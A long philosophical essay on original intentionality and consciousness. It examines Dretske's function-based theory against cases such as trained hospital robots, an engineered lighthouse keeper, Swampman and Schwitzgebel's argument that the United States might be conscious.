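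Dretske appeals to natural functions. In letters to Dennett, he wrote that definite meanings come from learning, and that an artefact could acquire original intentionality but could not have it when it is first made. Fodor objected that Dretske needs a sharp line between the training period, when a state is still getting its meaning, and the time afterwards, when it can be mistaken, but nothing marks the end of training.

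Dennett adds that if learning can give a state a definite meaning, evolution should be able to as well, since it also works by trial and error. A newly hatched cuckoo, for example, rolls the other eggs out of the nest before it has had time to learn to. Dretske replied that there are no innate beliefs. His later theory gives evolution a larger role, since it bases experiences on inherited functions.

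These objections show that nobody has explained exactly what makes a thought about horses a thought about horses, but they don't show that an interpreter gives the thought its meaning. There is also a good argument that interpreters could not be the whole explanation.

### Who interprets the interpreters?

The regress that Ryder describes for the users of instruments also arises when people interpret one another. Suppose Ann's belief is about rain only because Ben interprets it that way, and Ben's thoughts about Ann and the rain have their meaning only because Carla interprets them. Carla's thoughts then need an interpreter too, and so on.

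If the chain stops with Carla, nobody interprets her thoughts, so they mean nothing. She then gives no meaning to Ben's thoughts, and he gives none to Ann's. If the chain instead returns to Ann, who interprets Carla, it is like three cheques whose amounts read "the same as Ben's", "the same as Carla's" and "the same as Ann's", none of which a bank could pay.

An endless chain of interpreters wouldn't explain meaning either. Each person's thoughts would have meaning if the next person's did, but that would also be true if nobody's thoughts meant anything. There have also been only finitely many thinkers, and the first creature to have a thought had nobody to interpret it. So if any thoughts have meaning, some have it without an actual interpreter.

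Dennett avoids the regress because he doesn't require anyone to do the interpreting. His "intentional stance" is a strategy for predicting behaviour. A farmer who uses it on a fox assumes that the fox is rational, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predicts that it will try the gap in the fence near the hens. If this strategy predicts something's behaviour well, Dennett says, that thing is a believer "in the fullest sense of the word". Foxes behaved in this predictable way before there were farmers. To have beliefs, they need a pattern in their behaviour that an interpreter could find, even if no interpreter ever exists.

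On this reading, Dennett also rejects the first of the three claims, and people can be conscious without violating the independence criterion. Some of their thoughts may have no exact meaning, but that doesn't make those thoughts depend on someone else's mind, just as having no exact edge doesn't make a cloud depend on an observer.

This may no longer be a theory about interpretation. *Interpretivism* considers a theory that links a person's beliefs to her dispositions to produce certain strings of symbols. An Ideal Interpreter could work out the beliefs from the dispositions, but the theory doesn't need her, so it isn't a version of interpretivism. In a real version, the interpreter is essential and has beliefs and desires of her own. A philosopher who holds such a view has to explain what gives the interpreter's beliefs their content, and adding a second interpreter would start the regress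 again. Dennett can leave the interpreter out, and he doesn't call himself an interpretationist.

But if patterns are enough for belief, the survival robot has beliefs too. Anyone who watched it for a year without knowing who built it or why could predict that it would carry its capsule away from a flood. Its beliefs would not depend on its builder's mind, so the criterion would not exclude it. The vending machine shows a much simpler pattern, and its owners determine only which accepted coins count as mistakes.

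Dennett has another way to avoid the conclusion that nobody is conscious. In an essay sketching a theory of consciousness, he accepts that it is like something to be you or me, and not like anything to be a brick or a hamburger. Since he also thinks that no human thought has original intentionality in his opponents' sense, he must deny that consciousness requires it. He wants his theory to be continuous with psychologists' theories of perception, problem-solving and language use, and he fears that to the extent it succeeds, it will seem not to do justice to experience. Many of his critics have made that complaint.

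### Flies, edges and shadows

Scientists who study brains are also interpreters. Egan (2026) argues in *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation* that when these scientists say what a brain state represents, they add a "gloss", an informal description that serves their own purposes. For example, a state in a frog's visual system correlates with flies, with frog food and with small dark moving things. A researcher interested in the frog's place in its environment may say that the state means "fly", one studying the frog's survival may say "food", and one studying the mechanism itself may say "small dark moving thing".

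Egan thinks that under the gloss is a theory that describes causes in mathematical terms. Suppose a woman's hand is 10 centimetres to the right of a point on a table and 20 centimetres beyond it, and a cup is 30 centimetres to the right and 50 beyond. On one theory of reaching, her brain subtracts the first position from the second and finds that her hand must move 20 centimetres to the right and 30 away from her. Egan points out in *How to Think about Mental Content* that a sailor could use the same subtraction to find the course from his ship to a buried treasure. Cups and ships are not part of the mathematical description. The theorist adds them to show how the subtraction explains what interests her.

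Egan describes a similar case. A mechanism called Visua helps animals on Earth to see because its states vary with the edges of objects. On another planet, where light behaves differently, a physical duplicate of Visua also helps animals to see, but its states vary with shadows. A publisher wants an edition of a Visua textbook that will sell on both planets, so the textbook's author writes that the mechanism represents "edgedows", a category that includes edges and shadows. The new edition sells badly on Earth because readers there want to know how animals see edges. The mechanism is the same on both planets and in both editions, and the content assigned to it depends on what readers want explained.

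Orlandi (2026) is not persuaded by *Deflating Mental Representation*, the book that Egan summarises. In *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, Orlandi argues that our failure to say exactly what a toad's neurons represent does not show that they represent nothing, or that what they represent depends on our interests. This seems right, since a cloud has no exact edge and yet does not depend on us. Orlandi adds that a barometer can work as an altimeter or a tyre gauge, depending on what it measures and in what context. That example helps Egan as much as Orlandi, because people put the barometer in its context, which nobody did with the toad's neurons.

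*Decoding cognitive neuroscience* argues, against Egan, that content is part of the theory itself in some areas of cognitive neuroscience. If so, at least some brain states have content that isn't just a gloss.

If Egan is right and experiences consist in having content, then frogs and people had no experiences until somebody described them. She avoids this absurd result by denying that content is essential to experience. According to Orlandi, she holds that seeing something red is sensing in the way people normally do when faced with something red. A scientist's gloss on a person's brain would then not change that person's experiences. But Orlandi notes that this doesn't explain what the experience consists in. Someone like Dretske could accept this account and add that sensing in that way is representing red, and then the problem would come back.

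Egan also has to account for the theorist. A reader of her summary objected that anyone who talks about a prey-catching mechanism has already interpreted the frog. Egan answered that scientists describe what they want to explain in terms of meaning, but their explanations need not use such terms. This is a reasonable description of how the science works, but it does not address the regress. The theorist has purposes and means something by her gloss. If her purposes have content only relative to another gloss, we can ask who supplies that gloss.

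### Consciousness as the source of content

Defenders of phenomenal intentionality answer the regress by saying that some states have content because of what it is like to be in them, so no interpreter has to supply it. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Phenomenal Intentionality* quotes the claim that some conscious episodes are "intentional because phenomenal". Dretske holds the reverse, that they are phenomenal because they are intentional.

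Terence Horgan and George Graham extend the idea to states that are never conscious, such as the early stages of vision. They suggest that conscious states have their contents in their own right, and that only one assignment of contents to all the other states in a person's brain would fit with these and make the whole rationally coherent, just as a crossword with enough letters filled in has only one solution.

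Egan objects that researchers do not work this way. One theory holds that a Tunisian desert ant finds its way by keeping a record of its position. The psychologist who proposed it looked at the ant's movements, surroundings and errors, and did not need to know whether the ant feels anything. But Egan sets aside the question of whether conscious states have definite contents of their own, and Horgan and Graham's claim that they do is the part of their view that would stop the regress.

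Experience may not supply very specific contents. A quarter and a quarter-balboa feel the same to someone holding them with her eyes shut. If she is thinking about one and not the other, how the coin feels cannot explain why. Defenders of phenomenal intentionality usually appeal to causal connections to explain such specific contents. The feeling may still be enough to make her thought about something round and flat.

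If all content comes from experience in this way, the external version of the criterion is useless as a test. To find out whether the survival robot's plans have a meaning of their own, we would first have to know whether the robot is conscious.

### Conscious with respect to whom?

Lahav and Neemeh (2025), in *A Relativistic Theory of Consciousness*, give observers a different role. They hold that a system is conscious, or not conscious, only with respect to some observer, just as a train passenger is moving with respect to the platform but at rest with respect to the train. Suppose Bob is happy, and Alice examines his brain and finds only patterns of activity. Lahav and Neemeh say that the feeling of happiness exists with respect to Bob but not with respect to Alice, and that both are right.

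This is compatible with the labelling intuition because, on this theory, an observer's frame of reference depends on how her cognitive system works and where it is, not on how she describes things. Alice cannot end Bob's happiness by calling it brain activity, just as the woman on the platform cannot stop the train by calling it stationary. Bob's representation of an apple directly affects his memories, emotions and movements, but not Alice's. She can only look at his brain and form her own representations. To observe his experience, she would have to change her cognitive system so that it worked exactly as his does, which Lahav and Neemeh think is possible in principle.

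On this theory, consciousness is therefore relative to a frame of reference, but not observer-relative in the way that being a paperweight is. Outsiders could not make a mercury column conscious by treating it as having a point of view. According to Lahav and Neemeh, a system has experiences if it forms judgements about its experiences, and a mercury column forms no judgements.

The comparison with motion is also less exact than they suggest. No frame of reference is special when we ask whether a train is moving, but the question of whether there is something it is like to be Bob is about Bob's frame, and what Alice finds in his brain is not a competing answer. If the theory is right, everyone who understands the question should agree that Bob is conscious.

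Lahav and Neemeh's main argument concerns an artificial system, ALICE, built to have the same representations, memories and dynamics as Alice. Suppose ALICE has no experiences. When the two eat a madeleine, both still say it tastes good and judge that they are enjoying it, and no measurement either can make reveals a difference between them. In physics, observers whose measurements all agree like this are subject to the same laws. They conclude that if Alice is conscious, ALICE is too.

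This assumes that judging oneself to be conscious measures consciousness. The fuel gauges in two cars may both read full even though one is stuck and its tank is empty. Lahav and Neemeh could reply that a mechanic can look inside the tank, whereas nothing could reveal a difference between Alice and ALICE. But someone who thinks ALICE might lack experiences doubts that its judgements measure them at all, and the fact that those judgements agree with Alice's does not remove that doubt.

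If the argument works, it applies to ALICE even though people designed it to imitate someone else. On this theory, the effects that ALICE's representations have inside ALICE are what matter, regardless of why its designers put them there.

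## A robot built for a purpose and a chance duplicate of a person

Why ALICE's designers gave it its representations makes no difference to Lahav and Neemeh, but it matters a great deal to Dretske because he thinks a designer's purposes can give a machine only conventional representations.

Dretske (2000), in *If You Can't Make One, You Don't Know How It Works*, argues that people don't really understand a thing unless they know how to make one. They need a recipe whose ingredients they already understand. Being able to join the pieces is not enough, since Dretske's son once assembled a television from a kit and still had no idea how television worked.

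*Robot Intentionality III*, a set of philosophy course notes from Texas A&M University–Corpus Christi, quotes the essay's comparison between a recipe for thought and a recipe for candy. A recipe that lists candy as an ingredient doesn't help anyone understand what candy is. For the same reason, Dretske says, a recipe for thought can't include interpretations, even other people's.

This is an argument about explanation, although it resembles an argument for the independence criterion. Dretske grants that a cook can make candy out of other candy, although she won't learn what candy is by doing so. Similarly, a mind made partly from other people's interpretations would be a poor guide to what minds are, but it might still be a mind.

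Dretske also mentions things that need the right maker. Nobody can make a Rembrandt or a $100 bill in the basement, however good the result looks. The right ingredients are enough to make a mind if minds are like candy, but if they are like Rembrandts, a perfect copy of a mind could fail to be a mind because of where it came from.

According to the notes from Texas A&M University–Corpus Christi, Dretske accepts Searle's point that manipulating symbols by rules does not amount to understanding, and asks what else understanding requires. He thinks original intentionality is common, and that even a compass from a hardware store has it, because the needle points north whether or not anybody uses it to navigate. But a compass, like a speedometer, can be wrong only because people gave it a function. So a machine with a mind of its own would need states with functions that nobody assigned.

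### Three robots in a hospital

Schwitzgebel gives an example of a machine whose outputs people treat as speech. A robot that carries medicines in a hospital has a loose part that chirps as it moves, and the patients hear the chirps as greetings. The chirps mean "hello" only while the patients take them that way, so their meaning depends constitutively on the patients.

Engineers built another robot with a moisture sensor. When the floor is wet, the sensor's voltage rises and the robot slows down. The robot would still do this if the engineers died and everyone forgot what the sensor was for, so its behaviour depends on the engineers only causally. But on Dretske's account, the voltage has the function of indicating water because the engineers wanted it to indicate water. That function therefore depends constitutively on their purposes, even after their deaths, just as a painting is a Vermeer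 only because Vermeer painted it.

The third robot came from the factory with no rule about wet floors. The engineers put cameras in the ceiling to detect water and gave the robot a reward signal whenever it slowed down where a camera had detected some. At first it slowed down at random. After thousands of trips, an internal state that correlates with wet floors came to control its wheels, much as a state that correlates with the light came to control Stich's rat. The engineers did not choose which state would control the wheels.

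On Dretske's account, the trained robot's functions come from what it learned, even though the training served the engineers' purposes. Suppose the engineers meant the cameras to detect water, but they actually detect shine, so the robot learns to slow down on shiny floors, wet or dry. The state took control of the wheels because it indicated shine, so its job is to indicate shine. It does that job on a dry, polished floor, although the engineers wanted something else. If they had fitted the other robot with a shine detector by mistake, the detector would be wrong on every dry, polished floor, because its job would be to indicate water.

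So the trained robot's functions depend only causally on the engineers' purposes but constitutively on its training, because they consist partly in what that training reinforced.

Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, makes a similar distinction. He focuses on outcomes that a system produces robustly, from many starting points and despite obstacles. Such an outcome is one of the system's functions if designers intended it, or if evolution, learning or the organism's survival has stabilised it. Shea imagines a robot that finds its way to a power source and uses the energy to blow itself up. It has that function by design, although no learning process would have reinforced the explosion. But he sets design aside when explaining where underived content comes from, because what a system was designed to do depends on a designer's mental states.

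*Machine Intentions* describes a sceptic who asks how a robot could act of its own accord if its design completely determines its purpose and function. On this view, a Mars rover's actions merely extend those of the people who built it. The sceptic's view fits the robot with the moisture sensor better than the trained robot, whose design did not determine that any of its states would indicate shine.

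But learning may be too easy a test. Dretske's theory of agency requires that a system learn to produce some behaviour when it is in a certain internal state, partly because that state correlates with something in its surroundings. Butlin's *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* applies this requirement to two ways of training a machine. In supervised learning, the machine receives correct answers to copy, such as the labels "wet" and "dry" that people have given to photographs of floors. In reinforcement learning, it receives rewards that depend on what it does, as the hospital robot did.

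Butlin argues that supervised learning and reinforcement learning both satisfy Dretske's criteria, but that only reinforcement learning produces agents. This method is sensitive to how one output affects later inputs, so a robot trained this way might slow down now in order to take the next corner safely. Such a strategy would not help a program that sorts photographs. If Butlin is right, a machine can have learned functions without being an agent. His distinction does not settle whether such a machine has experiences.

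### Beliefs without experiences

In *Naturalizing the Mind*, Dretske holds that only evolution can supply the functions that experiences need, so the trained robot could not have experiences. He did tell Dennett that an artefact could acquire original intentionality. At most, though, the robot could believe that the floor is shiny, and the floor would not look shiny, or any other way, to it.

This result is odd. If learning is like adding numbers to a speedometer's blank dial, then evolution supplied the person's dial, a factory supplied the robot's, and training cannot change where either dial came from.

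Machines also make it harder to separate inheritance from learning. Suppose the hospital copies the trained robot's network into a hundred new robots. Before learning anything, each new robot has states that indicate shine, and no engineer decided which states these would be. The new robots inherited the functions of these states, but not through natural selection. A follower of Dretske could count these functions as systemic. She could instead insist that only evolution can produce systemic functions, but she would need to give a reason.

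She might say that people chose which network to copy, whereas nobody chose which animals would survive. But dog breeders chose which bloodhounds to mate because they wanted dogs that could follow a scent. It would be strange to conclude that a bloodhound has less of a sense of smell than a wolf, or that its experience of smell is partly borrowed from the breeders. The example shows that people's purposes can shape a sense that still belongs to the animal. It does not show that purposes could produce experience from nothing, because breeders started with a sense that wolves already had.

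### A woman made to keep a lighthouse

Suppose an engineer builds an adult woman, atom by atom, to look after his lighthouse. He gives her good eyes to spot ships, and nerves that respond to heat so that she will keep her hands off the lamp. Otherwise her body is like anyone else's. On her first evening she touches the lamp, pulls her hand away and cries out, and few people would doubt that she feels pain.

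Dretske's theory implies that the robot doesn't feel heat. The nerves in its hand have the job of indicating heat because a builder wanted them to, so they represent heat conventionally, as a thermometer does. Learning could give the robot only thoughts, not feelings.

The case also counts against the external version of the independence criterion, if that version covers designers as well as users. The engineer isn't part of the woman, and all her representations get their functions from his purposes when she first wakes up. Schwitzgebel can avoid this result by limiting the criterion to meanings that outsiders assign the way people assign them to a thermometer or a robot's noises.

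Many people believe that a god made human eyes for seeing. If Dretske is right, they ought to infer that they have never seen anything. They don't infer this, and they wouldn't even if they became certain that their religion was true.

He could reply that his theory is a hypothesis about what experience is, not an analysis of the word. Lalor (1998), in *Swampman, Etiology, and Content*, reports that others who base meaning on history defend themselves this way. If we discovered that a god had made us, we would give up the theory but still believe that we have experiences. Similarly, if chemists found no hydrogen in water, we would give up the theory that water is H₂O but still believe that there is water. This is a reasonable defence of a theory about human beings, but it makes the theory harder to apply to the woman in the lighthouse. If all the conscious creatures we know of evolved, we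 can't tell from them whether a creature could be conscious without having evolved.

Lalor himself accepts a wider range of origins. He thinks content requires a causal process that brings a creature's states into harmony with its surroundings, but any such process will do, even God's design as Descartes imagined it. The lighthouse keeper's eyes would meet this requirement. But the moisture sensor seems to meet it too, since the engineers fitted it because its voltage correlates with the presence of water.

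Someone who wants to include the woman and exclude the robot can point out that she uses her senses for her own ends, while the robot has no ends of its own. She may come to hate the lighthouse and row away from it, steering by stars her maker meant her to ignore. This is a good reason to treat them differently, but it concerns what each can do now. Both owe their functions to a builder, so if the builder's purposes do not prevent the woman from feeling pain, they are not what prevents the robot from feeling anything.

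### A man made by lightning

In 1987, the philosopher Donald Davidson published a story, quoted in *On Swampkinds* (Millikan 1996), about Swampman, a duplicate of himself that nobody designed. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson is standing nearby. The lightning destroys his body, and by coincidence the tree turns into an exact physical replica of him. The replica moves into Davidson's house and seems to write articles on philosophy, and no one can tell the difference.

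Davidson thinks the replica cannot recognise his friends, because it has never met them, and he does not see how it can mean anything by its sounds or have any thoughts. Millikan had described a similar duplicate in 1984 and denied that it would have beliefs, hopes or fears. Her main reason was that it had no evolutionary history, whereas Davidson was concerned with what the replica itself had never encountered.

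Davidson's example is persuasive about recognition. If Swampman tells one of Davidson's friends that it is good to see her again, he is mistaken, because he has never seen her before. But it doesn't follow that he has no visual experience of her face now.

Dretske bases experience on evolved functions, and Swampman's eyes and nerves have none, so he concludes that Swampman sees nothing and feels no pain. The obvious objection is that Swampman's brain is exactly like Davidson's, so he would feel whatever Davidson would feel. Behind this objection is what Dretske calls the Internalist Intuition, the idea that experiences cannot depend on things outside the head, even if thoughts can.

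As Skokowski describes it, Dretske's answer begins with how people know about their experiences. A child can see red without having the concept of red, but she needs that concept to be aware that something looks red to her. What a person's concepts are about depends on her history. So two people with identical brains could differ in what they are aware of when they attend to their experiences, and introspection can't show that those experiences must be the same.

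This weakens the idea that Swampman would notice if he felt nothing. But Dretske also holds that creatures can have experiences without being aware that they have them, as he says two-year-olds do. If having an experience is separate from being aware of having it, an argument that the awareness depends on history doesn't show that the experience also depends on history.

Another defence concerns mistakes. Lalor imagines having a heart attack just as a chance duplicate of him appears. Both men grip their chests. Lalor's heart is malfunctioning, because natural selection favoured hearts that pump blood and his is failing to do so. On this view, nothing has gone wrong with the duplicate, because the lump in his chest was never supposed to do anything. Lalor points to a similar example of Dretske's about a twin of a Toyota Tercel. If the original car's fuel gauge were stuck, the needle in a chance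 duplicate would be stuck too, but it would not be broken, since nobody had meant it to show fuel.

Millikan argues that the organs of Swampman, a chance physical duplicate of a person, function properly or improperly only relative to an observer's interests, like a stone used as a paperweight. If his brain makes good soup for cannibals, she says, "that is as much its function as thinking". On her account, nothing determines whether he uses his brain correctly, so he thinks neither truly nor falsely, and therefore does not think at all.

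These arguments give fairly good reason to think that a heart needs a history to be defective, but much less reason to think that Swampman's chest doesn't hurt. Whether an organ is doing what it is supposed to do is a separate question from whether its owner is in pain. A man might feel a sharp pain in an organ that had no function, and many people who are sure that Swampman feels pain may never have considered what his heart is for.

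Millikan considers whether the dispute is only about words. William James described people arguing over whether a man had "gone round" a squirrel that kept moving round a tree trunk so that it always faced him. He had in one sense and not in another, so the argument was only about what the phrase meant. Ordinary thoughts have a normal evolutionary history, personal history, arrangement of nerves and set of connections with the world. When one of these is missing, perhaps we can choose whether to use the word "thought".

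Millikan replies that how sciences group things matters. Students can learn about frogs in general by dissecting one frog, because frogs inherit copies of earlier frogs' genes and have faced similar pressures. Swampman shares no such history with human beings. If we expect him to salivate, it is only because he matches Davidson, who is human. She concludes that human psychology does not apply to Swampman.

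Even if she is right, Swampman could be outside human psychology and still burn his hand. And James's solution won't work for pain. Once we have described Swampman's nerves and past, we could perhaps agree on whether to call what he does "thinking", but whether the burn hurts him does not depend on what we agree.

### How long Swampman has to wait

On some historical theories, Swampman's states acquire content almost at once. Lalor supposes that a fly is bothering him just as his duplicate appears in a swamp. Both men start to wave a hand. The duplicate will soon stop if there is no fly near him, as Lalor would, but if there is one, he will keep waving and follow it with his eyes. Lalor claims that the states controlling the duplicate's hand are then about the fly, even if they weren't at the start, because the match between those states and the fly explains why he is still in them.

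Lalor thinks some contact with the world is necessary for a creature's states to have content. He imagines Swampman moving from planet to planet within instants, with a different fly-like species on each. Swampman never completes an act of perception, so nothing ties his states to one species and they have no content. Millikan and the philosopher Karen Neander would not accept Lalor's compromise, because they think learning can't give a creature's states content unless evolution has first given it basic ways of perceiving.

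Shea is closer to Lalor. He imagines two monkeys that lightning has made in a swamp. One reaches for any grape it sees, and the other reaches 15 degrees to the right of any grape it sees. When they first appear, neither monkey gets anything right or wrong. After a while the first has eaten some grapes, which have kept it alive and reinforced its way of reaching. Reaching the grape has become a function, and the monkey's internal states can represent the grape correctly or incorrectly. Shea accepts that neither monkey represents anything at the moment it appears, and he finds this much easier to believe than the claim that a swamp creature would never represent anything.

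It is easy to accept that Swampman's states have no content at first if they only control an arm unconsciously, which is roughly Shea's topic, since he sets consciousness aside. It is harder to accept this about pain. Suppose Swampman appears with one hand in a campfire. If experiences are representations and his states have no content yet, he feels no pain until he has had some contact with the fire. Lalor's theory would make the delay very short, but it would still be strange, because Swampman's nerves would be doing exactly what Davidson's would do in the same fire, and Davidson would already be in pain.

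### Functions that keep their owner going

For Shea, one source of function is that a part helps a self-producing system persist. This is a widespread suggestion, for which he cites Christensen and Bickhard. A heart, for example, pumps blood around the body, and the body keeps the heart alive. The heart can have this function without getting it from an interpreter or from natural selection.

Shea counts only contributions that have already been made, so his version still requires a little history. On a stricter version, functions would depend only on how a system maintains itself now. Swampman's heart would then have a function from its first beat, and the lighthouse keeper's heart would have the same function whatever her maker intended. The two theories would then differ on most of the cases.

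| Case | Dretske's theory | Present self-maintenance |
|---|---|---|
| Chirping robot | The chirps have no function of their own | The same, unless chirping helps to keep the robot running |
| Robot with a moisture sensor | The sensor has a conventional function | The sensor has a function of its own if slowing down protects the robot |
| Trained robot | It has learned functions, so at most thoughts | The same test as for the sensor |
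| Lighthouse keeper | Her senses have conventional functions, so she has no experience | Her senses have functions of their own |
| Swampman | He has no functions at first, and no experience | His organs have functions at once |

The robots are difficult to classify. If the robot with the sensor slows down only to avoid spilling medicine, slowing down does nothing for the robot. But the hospital may repair robots that don't spill things and scrap those that do, in which case the sensor helps the robot persist by pleasing people. This dependence on people is not obviously a reason to discount the sensor's role, since a baby's crying also keeps the baby alive by affecting other people's minds, and the dependence is causal in both cases.

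Having such functions is clearly not enough for experience. A candle flame helps to maintain itself by melting the wax that feeds it, but hardly anyone thinks the flame feels heat. Shea describes a simple device on wheels that moves along a line until it reaches a power source and recharges. He holds that its internal states represent its position. Its earlier visits to the power source help explain why it is still running. Someone who bases experience on self-maintenance must say what else the device would need to have experiences, just as Dretske had to explain why people don't experience zero-crossings.

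The stricter version also has trouble with perception. Swampman's heart helps him from the beginning, but a state that would make him jump out of the way of a car has not yet helped him. Shea objects to saying that the state has a function because it would help, since almost anything would help in some circumstances. The cartoon character Mr Magoo, for example, blunders about and is saved by a series of accidents. If every effect that could turn out well were a function, there would be far too many functions. Shea adds that past benefits can explain why a creature behaves as it does now, but future benefits can't.

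Some behaviour doesn't help the animal at all. Shea discusses an objection from the philosopher Paul Griffiths about male marsupials that put so much effort into a single mating season that they are much more likely to die. Some male spiders mate although the female will eat them. Shea says natural selection gives such behaviour its function. He can say this because he accepts several sources of function, but someone who accepts only self-maintenance can't. If they also think that experiences need functions of this kind, they must explain how the male spider could experience the female at all.

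The same difficulty arises for people. A man dying in hospital can see the snow through a window even though machines keep him breathing, nurses feed him, and nothing he sees will help him live longer. A defender of the self-maintenance account could say that his eyes helped to keep him alive until last week. That reply is sensible, but it relies on the man's past, so it doesn't work for Swampman, who has no past.

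## A nation whose representations depend on its citizens

The lighthouse keeper owes the functions of her senses to an engineer who is not part of her. A nation also owes many of its functions to people's purposes. The Census Bureau, for example, exists because members of Congress wanted to know how many people live in the United States. But the people who set up the bureau, run it and use its figures are parts of the nation. Schwitzgebel thinks this difference matters, but Dretske doesn't.

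### Rabbits, aliens and the United States

Schwitzgebel treats the United States as a concrete thing spread out in space, with people as some or all of its parts. He argues that if materialism is true, it probably has a stream of experience in addition to those of its members.

Materialists think people are conscious because of how the matter in them is organised. Most also think rabbits are conscious, and that intelligent aliens could be, even with bodies very unlike ours. This organisation therefore can't be very sophisticated, because rabbits have it, and it can't require nerve cells or a compact body, because conscious aliens could have neither. Materialists usually say brains are special because they process information in complex ways, pursue goals flexibly and monitor their own states. Schwitzgebel thinks the United States does all of these to a greater degree than a rabbit. Its army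 detects a mountain and marches round it, its Census Bureau counts its members, and its State Department tells other countries its positions.

Schwitzgebel also roughly compares the number of connections in a human brain with the number between people in the United States. A brain has about 10^11 nerve cells with about 1,000 connections each, or about 10^14 in total. The United States has about 3 × 10^8 people, and a human eye has about 10^8 light-sensitive cells. If we count one eye per person, and treat one three-hundredth of what those cells receive as information from other people, the total is again about 10^14. This count is generous, since most of what reaches the eye goes unnoticed. Schwitzgebel replies that something similar is true of the signals between nerve cells, and that mice, if they are conscious, need fewer than 10^8 nerve cells for it.

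Schwitzgebel does not claim to have proved that the nation is conscious. When he announced an early draft in *New Paper in Draft* (2012), he left readers four options: accept the conclusion, give up materialism, look for a good reason to keep materialism without the conclusion, or become sceptical of this style of metaphysics. In a later interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he called the idea a candidate for the truth. He gives some weight to how absurd it sounds, but not much, because he says nothing corrects bad intuitions about which aliens are conscious in the way that getting hurt corrects bad intuitions about cliff edges.

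### Dretske's objection

Schwitzgebel thinks that anyone sympathetic to Dretske's theory ought to accept that the United States is conscious. The Census Bureau has the function of indicating how many people live in the country, and its figure can be wrong. It has had this function from the beginning, so the function seems to be systemic rather than learned. Officials can use the figure to form new judgements, for example about how fast the population is ageing, much as a person forms beliefs from what she sees. The theory's only other requirement is that the representation be natural.

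Dretske denied that the nation is conscious. He told Schwitzgebel that its representational states are conventional because they depend on the conscious states of others.

His 1995 definition might already have excluded the Census Bureau, since people designed it and use it. But the wider wording also covers things nobody designed. When a harvest fails, the price of bread rises because of what millions of farmers, bakers and shoppers believe and want. None of them set the price up to indicate how the harvest went, but it still depends on their minds.

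We can therefore understand the objection narrowly or widely. On the narrow reading, a representation is conventional if its function comes from somebody's purposes. On the wide reading, which is much easier to attack, a representation is conventional if it depends in any way on somebody else's conscious states.

### Antheads and inhaled people

Schwitzgebel replies that citizens, unlike the people who label a thermometer or a robot, are not external agents. He says we should look at some cases with insiders before accepting the principle in its general form. He doesn't infer that dependence on insiders is always harmless, and he adds that the insiders' behaviour must be properly integrated with the whole.

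One of his cases is the Antarean antheads, imaginary aliens that look like woolly mammoths and act much like people. They visit Earth, learn our language, take jobs and run for office. They think about ten times more slowly than people, but they find tensor calculus easy and love Shakespeare. Each anthead's head and hump contain ten million insects instead of nerve cells. The insects are a fraction of a millimetre across, and each has its own sense organs and nervous system. Their interactions produce everything the anthead says and does, but no insect knows who Shakespeare was.

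Schwitzgebel thinks materialists should accept that antheads are conscious, because antheads behave as intelligently as we do and their insects could in principle carry out any computation that a brain can. If the insects are conscious too, an anthead's representations depend on the conscious states of others. The wide reading of Dretske's objection then implies that an anthead feels nothing, even if it weeps at *King Lear*.

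The other case comes from Block's *Troubles with Functionalism*. Putnam had stipulated that nothing capable of feeling pain has parts that can separately feel pain, to avoid saying that a swarm of bees could be a single subject of pain. Block imagines people much smaller than elementary particles, who fly spaceships that behave exactly as elementary particles do. Colonists settle in this part of the universe without knowing what its matter is made of. They grow food there and breathe the air. Bodies constantly exchange molecules with their surroundings, so after a few years the colonists consist mainly of tiny people in spaceships. Block thinks the colonists could still think and feel pain, because the change would not affect how their synapses work.

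Schwitzgebel adapts the example to a woman who inhales some tiny people, each of whom chooses to do the work of one nerve cell or part of one. She goes on saying that her coffee is too hot and that she is conscious. Schwitzgebel says that, on Dretske's principle, she would lose consciousness as the tiny people took over, even though she could not notice or report any change. It would also follow that two beings who said all the same things about Proust could differ in whether they had experiences, just because different things carried out their internal processes.

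Finally, Schwitzgebel suggests that national representations may be natural after all. He says that, seen from far enough away, the activities of nations are as natural as those of the groups of cells that make up animals. He thinks a follower of Dretske should care whether a function emerges from within a thing or is imposed from outside, and whether it belongs to the whole thing or only to a part. An anthead's opinion of Shakespeare and the official US position on Iran's nuclear programme both seem to him to emerge from within and to belong to the whole.

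### What the insects do not have to do

Suppose an anthead visiting Kenya sees a lion and backs away. Its insects have passed signals to one another and moved its legs, but none needs to know that it is inside an anthead, and none has decided that a pattern of signals will mean "lion". On Dretske's account, the pattern could get the function of indicating lions from the anthead's evolution and learning. The insects' minds are part of the representation's vehicle but do not determine its content.

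The same is true of the inhaled people. Evolution gave a cell in the woman's visual system the job of indicating edges long before she inhaled anyone. The tiny person who takes over the cell's work doesn't need to know what an edge is. He is copying a job the cell already had, though someone might say that its function now comes from his purposes because he chooses to do it. In Block's original example, the tiny people imitate particles rather than cells, and the colonists' nerve cells work as they always did.

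Dretske could therefore adopt the narrow reading and allow that antheads, colonists and the woman are all conscious. He would still have a reason to exclude the Census Bureau, because its function comes from people's purposes.

Schwitzgebel tries to make the antheads more like nations by giving the insects human intelligence, a change he thinks would not affect his argument. But an intelligent insect could do its job without assigning a meaning to anything. We need insects that deliberately give the anthead's states their functions to test the narrow reading.

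Block also thinks it matters how the minds of the parts contribute to the working of the whole. He contrasts the colonists with an artificial body controlled by a billion people, who use radios to imitate the functional organisation of a human mind. No test in psychology or neurophysiology would distinguish the colonists from ordinary people, but the radio operators work nothing like a human brain, and Block doubts that the body they control has experiences. The United States doesn't work like a human brain either, so his doubt seems to apply to it too.

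He has another reason for doubt, which applies less well to nations. If the artificial body screams, we don't need to suppose it is in pain, because people designed it to imitate our screams. Nobody designed the United States to imitate a person, so when it imposes an embargo, it isn't imitating human anger, even if the country feels nothing like anger itself.

### A line of stones

Many of a nation's representations exist only because people accept them. In Searle's account of institutions, people can give a thing a function that its physical features don't enable it to perform by collectively accepting that it has a certain status. He imagines a tribe that builds a wall around its territory. At first the wall keeps people in and out because it is hard to climb. Over the years it crumbles into a line of stones that anyone could step over, but everyone continues to treat it as the boundary.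 The stones mark the boundary only as long as people accept that they do.

The official US position on Iran is more like the stones than the wall. When a spokeswoman reads out a statement, her words express the position of the United States, not just her own, because people accept that she speaks for it. Their acceptance is part of what it is for her words to have that function. *What is it like to be a group agent?* (List, 2015) quotes the philosopher Raimo Tuomela, who concludes that a group of this kind "has only derived, extrinsic intentionality".

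The position on Iran also differs from an anthead's opinion of Shakespeare because the officials who drafted the position understood it before it became the nation's, whereas no insect ever had a view about Shakespeare.

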